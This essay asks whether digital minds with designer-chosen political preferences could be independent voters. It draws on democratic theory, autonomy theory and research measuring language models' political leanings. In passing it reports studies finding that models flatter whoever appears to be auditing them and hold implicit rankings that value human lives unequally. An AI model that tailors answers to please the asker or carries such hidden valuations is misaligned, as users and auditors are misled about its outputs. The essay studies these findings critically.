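# Designed Political Preferences and the Independence of Digital Voters

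## What is the question, and which kinds of independence are at stake?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. For questions of political membership, the term should cover only minds that have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, and that can take part in politics. Nobody knows of such a system today. If one existed, it would differ from human citizens in a way that matters a good deal to democratic theory, because some person or organisation, its designer, would have chosen its starting values. The designer could presumably choose its political leanings too. A designed preference is one that a mind has because a designer chose to instil it.

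The demos is the set of those entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions. The usual justifications of voting suppose that each member's vote expresses a view or an interest of their own. Designed preferences call that into doubt. Can a mind whose leanings someone else selected count as an independent voice? If it can, does anything go wrong when one designer makes a great many such voters? Both questions bear on legitimacy, which is a government's right to rule, as distinct from its power to secure obedience. Legitimacy may require voters without a single controlling author, meaning one person or organisation that chose their values and could have chosen others, or it may require something weaker.

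Digital voters are still hypothetical. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now, even when they are defined by outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, which leaves open whether they have experiences. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) hold that current AI systems are not persons, and they expect any future artificial persons to result from deliberate choices of architecture and training. If they are right, the first artificial candidates for citizenship would be designed. They also count a dozen US states that have considered bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood in advance.

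Expert forecasts offer weak evidence about how the public might react. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts what share of citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds ten years after the first one appeared. The 50 who answered gave a median forecast of 30 per cent and a mean of 32.3 per cent. The median forecast for basic protection from harm was 50 per cent. The survey's example of a civil right was self-ownership, so support for a vote in particular could well be lower. The sample also probably contains too many people who already take digital minds seriously, as Caviola and Saad acknowledge. Some respondents noted that developers might train their systems not to express any wish for rights, which would also be a designed preference and would help to keep digital minds out of the demos.

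### Who belongs to the people that decides

In political theory, the boundary problem, or demos problem, is the question of who should belong to the demos. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, was surprised by how little the classical treatises on democracy said about it. Theorists tended to assume that national or state borders settled the matter, as Song observes in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*. The natural democratic answer, that the people should decide who the people are, begs the question according to an objection set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry, since somebody must already have decided who gets to vote on it. A vote to decide that would need its own properly constituted demos, and so on without end. Many other theorists regard this regress as an embarrassment, but Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021)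 think that it and two related versions of the problem can be answered.

Two principles dominate attempts to draw the boundary on other grounds. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone the decision binds or coerces should have a say.

Both principles describe a relation between a decision and a being, but leave open what kind of being qualifies. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) raise this issue by applying the principles to AI. A program built to pursue a goal has interests in the thin sense that events can help or hinder the goal, and laws on its use affect those interests. So the all-affected principle, read literally, would admit ordinary software, and viruses too. Anyone who finds that absurd must have a narrower class of interests in mind. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg state this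 restriction as a condition of political patiency: the being must have properties that make its interests worthy of political concern. They favour a capacity for conscious experience over a capacity for autonomy, arguing that a test of autonomy would imply that the interests of small children deserve no political consideration.

The all-subjected principle needs a different supplement, because legal systems can declare almost anything a legal person. Some have given that status to rivers, which cannot obey or break a law. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg therefore add conditions of political agency. In the more demanding version, a member of the demos must be able to comply with the law and recognise it as legitimate, which requires moral judgement. They conclude that a plausible account needs both patiency and agency. Such an account would exclude a machine that could suffer but not make moral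 judgements, as well as one that reasoned well about justice but had no interests of its own at stake.

Philosophers dispute the patiency half of this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being without any experiences could still be a person in the sense used in John Rawls's political philosophy, provided it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, warn that disagreement about which systems are conscious could prove deep and hard to resolve. The puzzle about designed preferences remains whichever side is right, because even if a digital mind had everything patiency and agency require, somebody would still have chosen its politics.

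Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg consider whether it matters that an AI system's actions trace back to the intentions of the humans who design and use it. If this were a democratically relevant difference from human beings, they note, the question of whether to include AI systems would already be settled. They don't accept this quick answer, partly because AI systems might create other AI systems and so need not be made by humans. They also doubt that origin is relevant at all, drawing on the philosopher Christian List, who claims that a system above some threshold of autonomy is a new locus of agency, distinct from its designers, owners and operators, however it came to exist. They contrast this with Elena Popa's view that AI systems will never be independent enough to count as moral agents. They leave open whether an AI system could set its own goals or would only ever act on goals set by humans.

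List's claim, if true, answers one version of the worry, because a vote cast by a sufficiently autonomous mind is that mind's act and its maker has not voted twice. But the claim concerns who is acting, and a mind might be a new agent in List's sense even if a designer chose every political goal it pursues from a set of alternatives. Whether such a mind is independent enough to vote depends on what independence means.

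### Three ways to be independent

A voter can have at least three kinds of independence, and can lack any one of them while keeping the other two. Independence of will means that the preferences a voter acts on are the voter's own. Independence of judgement means that the voter's errors are not statistically tied to those of other voters. Independence from control means that nobody can now direct, threaten or rewrite the voter.

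Suppose a town is voting on whether to build a bridge. Years ago, a hypnotist secretly implanted a loathing of bridges in one resident, and the hypnotist has since died. Nobody else in town was hypnotized, so her errors are not tied to anyone else's, and nobody is left who could steer her. But she lacks independence of will, at least if a preference implanted without someone's knowledge is not that person's own. Theories of autonomy differ on why it would not be, and on whether later reflection could make it her own.

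Her neighbour has his own wishes and answers to no one. But he and three hundred other residents rely on the same traffic forecast, and the engineer who wrote it misplaced a decimal point. If the forecast leads him to the wrong vote, it will probably lead the others there too, so his judgement is not independent of theirs.

A tenant who has watched the ferry queues for years has worked out for herself that the town needs the bridge. Her landlord can find out how she votes and could evict her for it. He happens to want the bridge too, so he leaves her alone and she votes as she would have voted anyway. She still lacks independence from control, because her home would have been at risk if she had changed her mind.

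These failures cause different problems. If a voter's will is not her own, her ballot may not express her will at all. Control raises a worry about power, since whoever can direct ten tenants has close to ten extra votes. Independence of judgement matters mainly to people who value democracy because it tends to reach good decisions. Many of them rely on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out. It applies when voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is more likely than not to identify the correct one. If they all vote sincerely and independently of one another, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the probability is about 97.7 per cent by the binomial formula (the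 entry prints 99.97, which is too high). If all 10,000 copy one voter, it stays at 51 per cent.

Real cases fall between these extremes, and defining independence in them takes some care. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four probabilistic notions of it. Which one applies depends on how people form their opinions, including what evidence they share. Two people who read the same accurate report will tend to agree, and neither is at fault for that. A shared source of error is harmful, and a shared designer could be such a source.

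### Fifty thousand voters from one company

We can test these distinctions together with an example. A democracy has 1,000,000 human voters. A company creates 50,000 digital minds and designs them to favour lower taxes on computing. They are competent and law-abiding, and they endorse their view about the tax when they reflect on it. The company cannot alter them after creating them. They also meet whatever conditions of patiency and agency the right theory imposes, and they have the vote.

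Suppose everyone votes on a proposal to cut the tax. The humans reject it by 520,000 to 480,000, but all 50,000 digital minds vote in favour, so it passes by 530,000 to 520,000. Although the digital minds make up less than 5 per cent of the voters, they reverse any human majority against the cut that is smaller than 52.5 per cent. At exactly 52.5 per cent (525,000 to 475,000), the combined vote is a tie.

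The example also assumes that there are exactly 50,000 digital minds. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that "one person, one vote" presupposes persons whom officials can count. A system that can copy itself and merge with its copies may not count as a definite number of persons. In the example, each mind is a separate, lasting individual that neither copies itself nor merges with others.

By stipulation, these voters have independence from control. If the company later sold its data centres and came to want a higher tax on computing, the 50,000 voters it created would still oppose the tax. Their judgement on the tax is not independent, because the company gave them all the same leaning, and if that leaning is mistaken, they are all mistaken. Whether they have independence of will is contested. The preference came from outside, but they endorse it on reflection, which is more than many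 human voters could say of the politics they grew up with. The preference is also not obviously foreign to them, since digital minds would depend on computing power and electricity much as people depend on food, and nobody thinks it strange when people object to a tax on bread. An outsider might be unable to tell whether the company had planted a bias in them or had given them a preference they would have reached themselves by considering their own interests.

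A further worry remains even if all three kinds of independence are secure. Suppose a landowner who wants a land tax cut offers cheap houses to families who already favor the cut. Each family reached its view separately and for its own reasons, and the landowner has no hold over them once they have moved in, but he has still shifted the town's vote toward a lower tax. The settlers are a manufactured constituency, a group of voters whom someone brings into being, or into the electorate, to support a cause. The landowner's power came from deciding how many people with a certain opinion would be there to vote. A company that makes minds has the same power without having to find people who already agree.

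This power poses a problem for political equality, the principle that no member of the demos is entitled to more power over common decisions than another. In the example, each digital mind has one vote and so does each of the company's owners, so anyone who objects must be relying on a deeper idea of equality than the equal counting of ballots. There could also be far more than 50,000 digital minds. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, but the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude and counts systems with mind-like traits, which may have no claim to vote. Large numbers of digital minds might give their makers influence even without votes. Shiller suggests that because people pick up beliefs from those they talk to, regular contact with digital minds could give the companies behind them a good deal of social control.

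The boundary problem arises again if the 50,000 do not yet have the vote and the country holds a referendum on whether to admit them. Suppose the humans vote against admission by 510,000 to 490,000. If the digital minds may take part and all want to be admitted, admission carries by 540,000 to 510,000. Their ballots would look the same whether they were making a reasonable demand for a say in the laws they live under or giving engineered consent, the approval of an arrangement by minds that someone designed to approve of it. Their support might be engineered consent if the company gave them a wish for the vote along with their view on the tax.

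## How far can developers set a model's political leanings today?

The example of the 50,000 voters depends on the assumption that a company could decide what its digital minds would think about a tax. There are no digital minds to test this on, so the nearest evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers can partly control what the models write about politics, and researchers have been measuring the results since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

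In this research, a model's political leaning is a tendency to produce text that favours one side. It doesn't show that the model believes anything. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) wrote of opinions "manifested in" models to avoid implying that models have opinions as people do.

### Where a leaning comes from

Training begins with an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the developer has a base model, which can continue a document but is poor at answering questions. Developers choose the sources and filters, but the mix of political views mostly depends on what the selected text happens to contain.

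Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, estimated the political mix of the training data for three open models whose collections do not overlap. They sampled documents and used two language models to sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In the main collection behind one of the models, Olmo 3, 3.84 per cent of documents leaned left and 2.17 per cent leaned right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3. When the researchers checked their classifier against human labels, it missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so they probably understated the imbalance.

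Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on sample conversations written by people or other models. In preference training, people or AI systems compare pairs of answers, and the algorithm makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. The developer picks the samples and writes the raters' instructions, so it controls this material much more tightly than the web text. Little of the material is political, however. In Olmo 3's case, about 2.5 per cent of the documents leaned either way. A leaning could still arise by accident. If raters reward answers that are considerate towards minorities, for example, the model might extend that tone to answers about immigration policy.

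Some developers also write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has a rulebook called the Model Spec. An AI grader can score draft answers against such a document, and its scores can supplement or replace human ratings. Writing the document makes the model's politics an explicit choice, because someone has to state how the model should handle contested questions.

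Finally, instructions given at the time of use can change a model's leanings. The company that runs a service can place a system prompt, a block of text that the user normally doesn't see, ahead of every conversation. Users can add their own instructions. These instructions don't change the model's parameters, so a company can alter a leaning in an afternoon, even if it had no part in training the model.

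Only part of a model's leaning is therefore deliberate. Designers don't choose a slant that comes from web text, so if a digital mind acquired its politics that way, its preferences would not strictly be designed. The distinction is less clear once a developer has measured the slant and decided not to change it.

### What the tests found

The early evidence came from questionnaires made for people. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, ten times each, in the winter of 2023–24. Most of the models scored left of centre on most of the tests. On the Political Compass Test, which scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social axis, the average model scored −3.69 (left) and −4.19 (libertarian). The exception was the Nolan Test, on which most of the same models scored in the centre. Rozado took this as a reason to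 examine the tests themselves more closely.

Rozado also tested five base models, and they scored close to the centre, which could mean that the leaning enters during fine-tuning. But their answers were often incoherent and their scores looked much like random ones, and he called the result inconclusive. His follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again found centrist scores that were open to the same doubt.

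Ceron and colleagues have since given good reason to think that the leaning starts earlier. They tested their models on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, using 72 versions of each statement and sampling 30 answers to each version. With 2,160 answers per statement, a weak tendency can be detected even when many answers are inconsistent. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated at 0.88 with those in the models' answers, and most of the base models already showed the pattern. This is strong evidence but not proof that the text caused the stances, because the training collections were very similar to one another in their stances on the eight issues, and no model in the comparison was trained on right-leaning web text.

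Later tests with more models or more questions have mostly had similar results. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists a 2024 study of 43 models, in which 76 per cent leaned Democratic on that year's US presidential race. It also lists a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 political statements, on which every frontier model tested scored left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 closest to neutral.

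A model's political leanings vary with who built it. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to "tell me about" 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a fresh conversation, the same model rated how favourable each description was. Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders than American models prompted in English did, while the American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes than xAI's Grok, which favoured figures associated with national sovereignty.

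The paper's title overstates what its design can show. Buyl and colleagues compared models by company and country, but did not measure the creators' ideology. They say they did not try to identify causes, since most developers disclose too little about how they work. Language mattered as well as origin, because the same model gave different assessments in different languages. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok more than Gemini, which fits poorly with the idea that a model simply copies the politics people associate with its maker. The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, but tested models from 2024.

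Some patterns are very unlikely to be anybody's choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, and each time the model had to pick one. They then treated each outcome's utility, meaning its value in the model's ranking, as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². On this assumption, the probability that the model picks x over y is

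P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the formula fits a model's choices well, they hang together as a single ranking. The fit improved with the size of the model, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, but z over x). GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and it is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI wanted that.

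Mazeika and colleagues used the same method on 150 US policy proposals and compared the models with simulated American politicians. The models clustered tightly, consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. Larger models also had more similar rankings overall, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attributed to overlapping training text. If they are right, models from competing companies could share errors as well as leanings.

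They describe this as the emergence of value systems in a meaningful sense, which claims more than the data support. A consistent ranking shows that a model's answers fit together when it has to choose between two options, but those choices cannot show whether anything like a conviction lies behind the ranking.

### Whether the form of the question decides the answer

The main objection to this kind of research is that the questionnaire produces much of what it seems to measure. Röttger and colleagues examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When their prompts didn't demand that the model pick an answer, four of the ten models never gave a valid one, and even the most compliant failed to do so about a quarter of the time. Most earlier studies had avoided this problem by ordering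 the model to choose, but a choice that a model makes only when ordered to is weak evidence of a leaning.

Small changes of wording also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis with one phrasing of the question, and −3.2 and −4.4 with another that meant the same. The gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020. Röttger and colleagues then asked the models for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. The other model in this experiment, from the French company Mistral, did the same on 23. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to a particular use and a particular kind of question.

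Rozado replied that models lean in much the same direction each time they are tested. He had wrapped his questions in randomly chosen phrases, and the scores still varied little between repetitions (the median coefficient of variation was about 8 per cent). Röttger and colleagues' figures partly support him, since both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten phrasings. The two sides' findings are compatible, because the direction of a leaning can be fairly stable while its exact position depends heavily on the test.

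Researchers have since built tests that answer more of the objection. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) takes 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from records of real conversations. It combines them with 212 political issues in three framings, which makes about 2.49 million prompts. The researchers ran a sample of 636,000 on eight models. With neutral framings, each model took one stance in at least half of its responses on at least 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and its usual stance was neutral or ambivalent on 69 of them and for or against on 111. The models had very similar biases, and on a subset of 20 issues all of them were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters. So the leaning doesn't disappear in realistic use, though the test covers only requests for help with writing, in English.

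*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight models on the Political Compass in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer format and other features. Averaged over these combinations, most models still scored as libertarian-left. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all had a large influence on a model's score.

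Even a test with well-varied wording may miss sycophancy, the tendency of models to adapt their answers to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six frontier models on three standard instruments, changing only what the asker said about their own identity. They concluded that the usual audits partly measure how models accommodate whoever the auditor appears to be. In their view, a model has a profile of responses to different people, which no single point on a scale can describe. We normally assume that a human voter who shades an answer to please a pollster still has an underlying preference, but these results give no comparable reason to assume that a model does.

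### How precisely a developer can choose

Developers can deliberately shift a model's political leaning. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in three directions. He trained LeftWingGPT on 34,434 snippets (7.6 million tokens) from left-leaning magazines and authors, together with artificial left-leaning answers, and RightWingGPT on 31,848 snippets (6.8 million tokens) from right-leaning sources. He trained DepolarizingGPT on material meant to integrate the two perspectives. On the tests, the first two moved in the intended directions and the third ended up nearer the centre. The amounts of text are tiny by the standards of the field. Olmo 3's main training mix has six trillion tokens, according to its name, which is nearly a million times as many as either partisan set.

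Mazeika and colleagues chose a more specific target, the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They drew the members' profiles from US census data, recorded how the members chose between pairs of outcomes, and fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reproduce the distribution of those choices. On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political bias visibly shrank. But a language model played the citizens, so the target partly reflected how a developer had trained that model.

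Prompts are an easier way to control a model's political leanings, but they also have limits. In the IssueBench experiments, a positive or negative framing could get the models to take either side on most issues, but strong default stances were harder to overcome. Chatterjee found that giving a model a political role had measurable effects on other tasks, but these varied by task and dataset, so a developer could not predict them from the model's position on the political compass alone.

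The evidence suggests that a developer can set the direction of a leaning cheaply and fairly reliably, but has much weaker control over its exact strength, its consistency across situations and its side effects. A company that wanted one of today's models to favour lower taxes on computing could probably get that answer most of the time, but not dependably in every language, in every format and for every questioner. The task may be easier than this suggests, because most of the published experiments use small or old models, and a leading company may have better methods that it doesn't publish. A ballot paper also has fixed wording, so anyone who wanted to manufacture votes would need to control the answer to only one form of the question.

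### What developers and governments ask for

The large developers say they want their models to have no political leaning. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction, and promises objectivity by default with the user in control. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI details progress in reducing political bias in LLMs, including GPT-5*, the company's test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics and scores answers on five kinds of bias. In a summary that appears in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI reports that its models stay close to objective on neutral prompts and show moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It says its GPT-5 models improved on their predecessors by 30 per cent.

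OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations with a chatbot presumably have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The company also defined political bias, built the test and graded its own products. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* reports that the company has also held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum.

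Anthropic's test pairs prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, and a Claude model grades whether the two responses are equally good. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, a model from Meta. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response was polite and neutral but had not done what the user asked. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what fairness requires.

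The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 presents a similar standard as part of Claude's character. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Anthropic compares the role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It adds that balance does not justify vagueness where the evidence is clear, and lets companies that build products on Claude change some of these defaults.

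In the United States, an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put these conditions into contracts. The rules cover only government purchases, so companies can still sell other models to the public. Much of the measured slant may also come from web text without anyone having intended it, and the clause on intentional encoding would not cover that slant.

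China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer AI services to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that set tests for these requirements. Providers must reject a source of training text if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful, and must show that their model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it ought to refuse. Because the rules cover both training text and answers, the state helps shape the political leanings of every model that complies.

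### Neutrality as a designer's choice

A developer who wants a neutral model still has to decide what it should be neutral between. The midpoint between two American parties would be an odd centre for Denmark or India. Mazeika and colleagues based their target on the choices of a simulated American public, and a different census would have given a different target. Rozado's DepolarizingGPT drew on the ideas of one think tank. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI treats political bias as an open research problem with no agreed definition across the industry.

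Somebody must also decide which questions call for neutrality. IssueBench includes racial discrimination, domestic violence and the Holocaust, and hardly anyone wants a chatbot to present both sides of those. It also includes gender-inclusive language and AI regulation, on which citizens disagree. Any list that separates settled questions from open ones is political, because people who lose an argument often insist that it was never settled. Buyl and colleagues go further and read their results as support for philosophers who hold that neutrality is always culturally and ideologically defined. They would rather have governments require openness about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating than enforce neutrality by law. One can accept this advice without accepting the philosophy. Some answers are plainly more lopsided than others, even if none is neutral by everyone's standard.

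The same point applies to the 50,000 voters. If the company had designed them to be neutral on the computing tax and they had split evenly, the cut would have failed by 545,000 votes to 505,000, as the human majority wanted. But the company would still have chosen what 50,000 citizens thought about a tax on something they need to live, and it could have chosen differently.

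## Can a preference chosen by a designer be the mind's own?

Philosophers treat independence of will as part of autonomy, or self-government. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, contrasts autonomy with having one's actions and desires imposed from outside. He adds that an outside cause is not always an imposition, since all human desires have outside causes. Theories of autonomy disagree about which causes undermine it, and why.

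We can call one of the 50,000 digital voters Nora. Like the others, she was designed to favour a lower tax on computing and endorses that view on reflection, and the company can no longer alter her.

### Endorsing one's own desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test that depends only on how a person's desires fit together, including her desires about her other desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away acts on a desire she doesn't identify with when she lights up. If she is instead happy to have the craving, then on Frankfurt's account it is her own. Nora wants the tax cut and also wants that desire to guide her vote, so she passes the test.

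But a designer can install the endorsement along with the desire. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulated brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers and then trains until her goals suit its purposes. She holds these values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. As a precaution, the company also gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on them. Emma would presumably endorse her values if anyone asked. Requiring a further desire that approves of the endorsement wouldn't help, because training could supply that too. Frankfurt was willing to accept this result, because he held that if a person identifies with a desire, it makes no difference how she came to do so.

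Gerald Dworkin defended a similar test in the 1970s but added a condition of procedural independence. As Bales states it, a person's mental states must have developed independently enough of illegitimate influences such as hypnosis and gaslighting. A story by Alfred Mele shows why someone might want this condition. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Both women now endorse the same desires, so Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both, yet Bales finds it natural to say that Ann is autonomous and that Beth's autonomy has suffered badly.

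Procedural independence explains the difference if we already know that hypnosis is illegitimate. To apply it to Nora, we would have to know whether the company's training is more like hypnosis or whatever made Ann industrious, and we can't learn that from the condition alone.

### Looking back at the process

In 1991, John Christman proposed letting the person judge how her desire developed. Roughly, a desire is someone's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational, and nothing can have disabled it. This is a historical theory, because the same desire can be one person's own but not another's if they acquired it differently.

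Suppose Nora learns from the company's files that it chose her opinion to protect its profits. If she is appalled and wishes she could be rid of the opinion, she fails Christman's test, even though she was content with it the day before. She passes if she concludes that she has good reason to want cheap computing, whatever the company's motive. Emma also fails, because her aversion to examining her values is the kind of interference that Christman's conditions exclude.

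Christman's test works less well for a mind that had its leaning from the start. Beth had a life before the hypnosis, and we can ask whether that earlier Beth would have resisted. Nora had no earlier self, so only the finished Nora can assess how the company made her, and the leaning is already part of her judgment. A company could also make minds that reflect clearly and don't care where their values came from. Plenty of people are like this. They vote as before even if you tell them that they would belong to the other party had they grown up two streets away. So the test can expose a preference that depends on the voter's ignorance of its source, but passing it is weaker evidence of ownership when the designer has also set the voter's attitude to being designed.

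### Being subject to another's will

Joseph Raz holds that autonomy also depends on how people treat one another. He writes in *The Morality of Freedom*, in a passage Bales quotes, that "Coercion and manipulation subject the will of one person to that of another." On such a relational theory, Nora's approval of her origins doesn't rule out a problem with her autonomy, because any such problem would lie in what the company did to her.

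Bales proposes that an influence is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for someone's agency. Blind forces cannot disrespect anyone, so if Nora had picked up her view of the tax by accident from web text, as language models seem to pick up much of their slant, the influence would not be illegitimate in this way. Bales thinks design is not always disrespectful either. He disagrees with Maciej Musiał, who argued in 2017 that intentionally selecting an AI's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. Bales doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a creator god turned out to have designed him. He suspects that a maker can preserve a creature's autonomy by choosing goals with its flourishing in mind and leaving it plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue them.

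Suppose two companies run the same training on the same data and produce identical minds. The first does so because it thinks minds who live on computing power ought to care what it costs, and the second because it wants a tax cut. On Bales's account, a voter from the first company may be autonomous while her twin from the second is not, and only the companies' motives would distinguish them. A defender of the relational view can accept this, since whether a banknote is a gift or a bribe also depends on why it was given. But it seems strange that a motive neither voter ever knew about should determine whether her ballot expresses her will. The relational view is better at explaining what the second company did wrong than at establishing whether its voter's preference is her own.

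### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers of free will have argued about people much like Nora for about thirty years. The usual target is compatibilism, the view that people can act freely and responsibly even if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens (determinism). Responsibility for an action is not quite the same as ownership of a preference, but compatibilists explain responsibility by conditions such as sound reasoning, self-control and the absence of compulsion, which overlap with the tests above.

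Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, sets out Mele's version and criticises it. Diana, who knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She assembles a zygote in a woman named Mary, choosing the arrangement of its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up mentally healthy and deliberates well. When the time comes he judges the planned action to be the best one, and he performs it for that reason. The argument then runs:

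1. Ernie is neither free nor morally responsible for anything, because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the origin of Ernie's zygote and that of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument reaches its conclusion by smaller steps. In every case Professor Plum kills a person named White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists have proposed. In the first case, neuroscientists manipulate his brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life and then left him alone. In the third, a strict upbringing made him what he is, and in the fourth he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. The argument has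 these premises:

1. Plum is not responsible in the first case.
2. No difference between one case and the next affects his responsibility.
3. Therefore he is not responsible in the fourth case, and nobody else is responsible if determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does.

Nora is closest to Ernie and to Plum in the second case, but her designer's plan is less complete. In the version philosophers usually discuss, Diana plans everything Ernie ever does, while the company planned only Nora's opinion about a tax.

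Some compatibilists give the hard-line reply, which denies the first premise. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, defends it against Pereboom. He grants that it is attractive to judge a radically manipulated agent unfree, but argues that we should resist doing so. On this view, if Ernie deliberates as well as anyone and acts on his own conclusions, he has all that freedom requires. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer imagines a case in which Ernie's parents conceived him in the ordinary way, but with the aim that he would do a certain thing thirty years later. Fischer thinks their aim has no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for doing it. Ordinary people may not find the first premise as obvious as philosophers do. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, argues that their intuitions about such cases do not support the zygote argument.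 If the hard-line reply is right, Nora's preference can be as much her own as anyone's.

The soft-line reply accepts that the manipulated agent is unfree but denies the second premise by finding some difference between that agent and ordinary people. Kearns shows that it is hard to defend both of Mele's premises at once. If determinism alone makes Ernie unfree, the first premise assumes what the argument was meant to prove. If Diana's manipulation is part of what makes him unfree, then he differs from people whom nobody manipulated, and the second premise fails. Kearns also describes an indeterministic universe in which, every few seconds, Ernie runs a small risk of becoming incapacitated. This never happens, and he does everything Diana planned. If he is still unfree, determinism can't be the reason. Kearns suggests that Ernie might be unfree because Diana has made him her tool, but finds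 it far from obvious that this Ernie is unfree at all.

Whether the soft-line reply counts against Nora's preference depends on which difference it relies on. If the difference is that someone else planned the agent's conduct to serve the planner's ends, her preference is suspect. Other versions of the reply don't cast doubt on it. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), for instance, deals only with Pereboom's first case, in which the neuroscientists intervene directly, and nobody now intervenes in Nora's thinking.

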